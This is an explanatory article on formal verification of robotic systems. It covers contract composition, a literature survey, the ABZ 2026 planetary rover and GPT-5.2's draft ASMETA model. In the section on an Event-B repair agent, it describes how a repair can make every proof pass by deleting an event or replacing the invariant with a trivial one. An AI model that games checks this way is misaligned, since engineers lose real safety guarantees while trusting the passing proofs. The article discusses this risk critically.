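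Even with a perfect detector, the conclusion is a little stronger than the contracts seem to justify. The planner's contract, as the paper describes it, requires routes to be connected and free of obstacles, but the goal appears only in the more detailed Event-B model. The agent's contract guarantees the shortest of the routes it is offered, which need not be the shortest one on the grid.

Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2022), in *A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems*, developed the method further, in a paper last revised in August 2026. They added rules for parts with several inputs, where "eventually" causes trouble. Suppose a planner needs both the rover's position and a list of obstacles:

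| | First moment | Second moment |
|---|---|---|
| Reported position | Correct | Out of date |
| Obstacle list | Out of date | Correct |

Each input is eventually correct, but the planner never has two correct inputs at the same time. The rule therefore assumes that an output stays valid once a part has produced it, although a moving rover's position soon becomes out of date. The user has to make sure that the assumption holds.

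The join also lacks a complete proof. Luckcuck and colleagues apply the rules by hand and omit the proofs that the rules are sound, which they regard as obvious. This seems fair for the simple chain. More seriously, they do not formally connect each contract to the method used for that part. If one engineer writes a contract in logic and another writes an Event-B model from it, no tool checks that the two mean the same thing.

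As a backup, a program called VANDA generates a monitor from each contract. The monitors check only the guarantees, since an assumption about another part's output is usually covered by that part's own guarantee. Assumptions about the physical surroundings would need separate monitors. Because the monitors read the messages between programs, they could not check whether the detector's list was missing an obstacle.

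Combining methods can still be worth the effort. In an earlier study that Luckcuck and colleagues describe, a model checker could not verify a rover's planner on grids larger than 4 × 4. A proof in Event-B covered grids of every size, but only for a simplified planner. In another example, from the workshop report, engineers formalised 20 requirements for a robot arm for catching space debris. Tests on real hardware revealed gaps in requirements that had looked satisfactory in simulation.

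### How often researchers use these methods

Azaiez, Anisi and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots*, searched for research on this subject published from 2007 to 2024. They began with 20,764 search results and ended with 181 relevant papers. A paper could count towards more than one approach:

| Approach | Papers |
|---|---|
| Model checking | 130 |
| Monitoring and other checks at runtime | 24 |
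| Theorem proving | 18 |
| Automatic construction of plans | 17 |
| Automatic construction of controllers | 15 |
| Formal specification only | 6 |

Researchers combined several formal approaches in 31 papers, or 17%, up from 13% in a survey published in 2019. Theorem proving is still much less common than model checking, but its use has grown in recent years.

The number of papers that applied formal methods to at least one learned component also happens to be 31. The yearly number has tended to rise since 2018, but it was still only six in 2024. These papers used much the same mix of approaches as the others, so learned components do not seem to have produced a distinct way of working yet.

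Only five papers in the survey described the robot in a process algebra such as CSP, and only four in a set-based language such as Event-B. The search probably missed some of this work because it did not include Springer Link, the database of the publisher of the ABZ proceedings, or use "refinement" as a search term. Google Scholar, which does cover Springer's books, supplied only about 1,000 of the initial results. The survey counts research papers, so it cannot show how many robots in use have undergone any formal verification.

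### A rover that must never run out of battery

For its 2026 meeting in Tokyo, the ABZ conference set a planetary rover as its modelling problem. The rover inspects its surroundings partly on its own, and its software covers planning, communication, maps, vision and power. Some of the requirements for its battery are, in shortened form:

| Label | Requirement |
|---|---|
| SL1 | The rover never runs out of battery. |
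| HI1 | It must recharge if the battery is too low to reach the goal and then a charger. |
| G2 | When it must recharge, the nearest charger becomes its goal. |
| G5 | If the planner finds no route, the rover awaits instructions. |
| BM2 | The reported battery level is 5% less than the measured one. |

SL1 is a property of the whole rover, and the others are rules for its parts. To derive SL1 from HI1, a modeller would need an invariant such as

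```
battery  ≥  cost(position to goal) + cost(goal to charger)
```

If the goal is 18 squares away, the charger is 15 squares beyond it, and each square uses 1% of the battery, the rover needs 33% to set out. Each square it crosses then lowers both the remaining charge and the charge it still needs by one percentage point, so the invariant continues to hold.

This argument fails in abnormal situations. Crossing soft ground may use more than 1% of the battery per square, or a rock may block the only way to the charger. In the second case, G5 requires the rover to wait for instructions. If waiting uses power and the instructions take too long, the battery runs out even though every part has followed its own rule.

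Two papers in the conference proceedings *Rigorous State-Based Methods* (2026) address the problem. One of them, *Formal Modeling and Analysis of a Planetary Rover under Abnormal Scenarios with Quint*, is about such situations. Quint is a specification language with a simulator and a model checker. Its developers recommend it for checking programs that language models have written. A person reviews the specification, which is shorter and more abstract than the code, and automatic tests then compare the code with it.

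### A first draft by GPT-5.2

The second answer uses a language model to write the formal model. In *Can Large Language Models Support Modeling Systems with ASMETA?*, Bombarda, Bonfanti and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 the rover's description, an ASMETA tutorial and related documents. ASMETA is the set of tools for abstract state machines that the same group used for the highway car. They asked GPT-5.2 to model the battery-related parts, with 12 requirements in total, and left out vision, maps and communication.

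GPT-5.2 quickly produced a complete draft in seven files, and every file contained at least one problem. After a second, more detailed prompt, three files were free of the problems the team had listed. The engineers repaired the other four by hand, and further faults then appeared when they ran the model:

| Stage | Problems |
|---|---|
| First draft | Missing export statements, functions that do not exist, wrong notation, missing starting values, a misplaced invariant |
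| Second draft | A misused selection function, a misplaced invariant, a missing conversion from real numbers to integers |
| Simulation | Variables declared twice, contradictory updates, types that would require a list of every possible route |
| Test scenario | Attempts to set a variable that only the model may change |

Most of the early problems were syntax errors, which a compiler finds immediately. The team noticed that GPT-5.2 did worst with constructs that had few examples in the documentation. OpenAI has since released stronger models, which may well make fewer of these mistakes.

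The contradictory updates are more interesting because they come from a misunderstanding of what the language means. In simplified form, two of the rules were:

```
load   if recharge ∧ a route exists   then route := way_to_charger,  moving := true

move   if moving ∧ route not empty    then position := first(route),  route := rest(route)
       if moving ∧ route empty        then moving := false
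```

An abstract state machine applies all its rules at the same time, at the end of each step. GPT-5.2 had written the rover's rules as if each took effect immediately, as in an ordinary program. If the rover is moving, has finished its route and needs to recharge, the rules set `moving` to both true and false in the same step. The rules as printed can also clash in a more common situation, when a moving rover needs to recharge with part of its route left. One rule then replaces the route with the way to the charger, while another removes a square from the old route.

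To test the repaired model, the team generated five random scenarios and asked GPT-5.2 to explain them, which it did, correctly noting that the rover never moved. They then asked it to write a scenario in which the rover travels from (0,0) to a charger at (2,3) and opens its solar panels. This scenario failed at first, partly because GPT-5.2 had set a forbidden variable and partly because some of the guards that the engineers had added to prevent contradictory updates were too strict and blocked the intended behaviour. It passed after further corrections.

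Bombarda and colleagues call their study a proof of concept. They tested one language model on one problem and report no success rate. The study shows that GPT-5.2 could save typing and produce something to discuss, but not how much time experts would save once repairs are counted. They also used only simulation and test scenarios, and did not prove that the formal model satisfies the 12 requirements.

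### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

Wang, Zuo and colleagues, in *Event-B Agent*, address Event-B directly with an agent, based on a language model, that writes models and repairs them. Repair is a natural task for such a program because Rodin reports exactly which proof obligations have failed. But a repair that removes every failure is not necessarily a good one. In the first gate model, the obligation for `open` failed because someone could open the gate while the motor was running. At least three changes would remove the failure:

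| Change | Proofs | Resulting machine |
|---|---|---|
| Add `motor = off` to the guard of `open` | All succeed | Works as intended |
| Delete the event `open` | All succeed | Nobody can open the gate again |
| Replace the invariant with one that is always true | All succeed | The gate can open while the motor is running |

Rodin would accept all three. Comparing refusals with those of the original specification would expose the second, as with the dead sensor. Someone can reject the third only if they know that the invariant was meant to protect people's hands.

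Finding proofs for a fixed statement is a much safer task to give to a language model. A sound prover rejects an invalid proof whoever wrote it, so a mistake wastes only time. Language models could also take over a lot of manual work, since people had to guide most of the proofs for the Hybrid Level 3 trains and all of those for the car with the unverified planner.

No such check exists for the statement itself, and experts get statements wrong too. One of the conditions that the Curiosity team proved in Dafny was

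```
wind < 5 ∧ radiation < 5  ⇒  environment = Fine
```

A program that always reported "Fine", even in a storm, would satisfy this condition. Protecting the rover requires the reverse condition, that wind and radiation are both low whenever the program reports "Fine". Dafny correctly proved the condition the team had written.

In the ABZ rover, SL1 became the invariant that the reported battery level is greater than zero. Whether this leaves the rover with a reserve depends on what BM2 means by "5% less":

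| Measured level | Five percentage points less | Five per cent of the reading less |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45% | 47.5% |
| 7% | 2% | 6.65% |
| 2% | −3% | 1.9% |

With the first meaning, the invariant keeps the measured level above 5%. With the second, it holds until the battery is empty, so BM2 adds no reserve. A prover can work with either meaning but can't determine which is intended. A language model would probably choose one without mentioning the other, and a hurried engineer might do the same.

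In the ASMETA model, the measured level is an input, and whoever writes a test scenario sets it at each step. A passing scenario therefore shows only that the chosen levels were above zero. Proving SL1 would require the model to calculate the level from the distance the rover has driven.

Bombarda and colleagues mention research that uses language models to translate Event-B models back into English. An engineer who does not read Event-B could then compare the translation with the original requirement. The comparison would help with the battery level only if the translation were more precise than "5% less".
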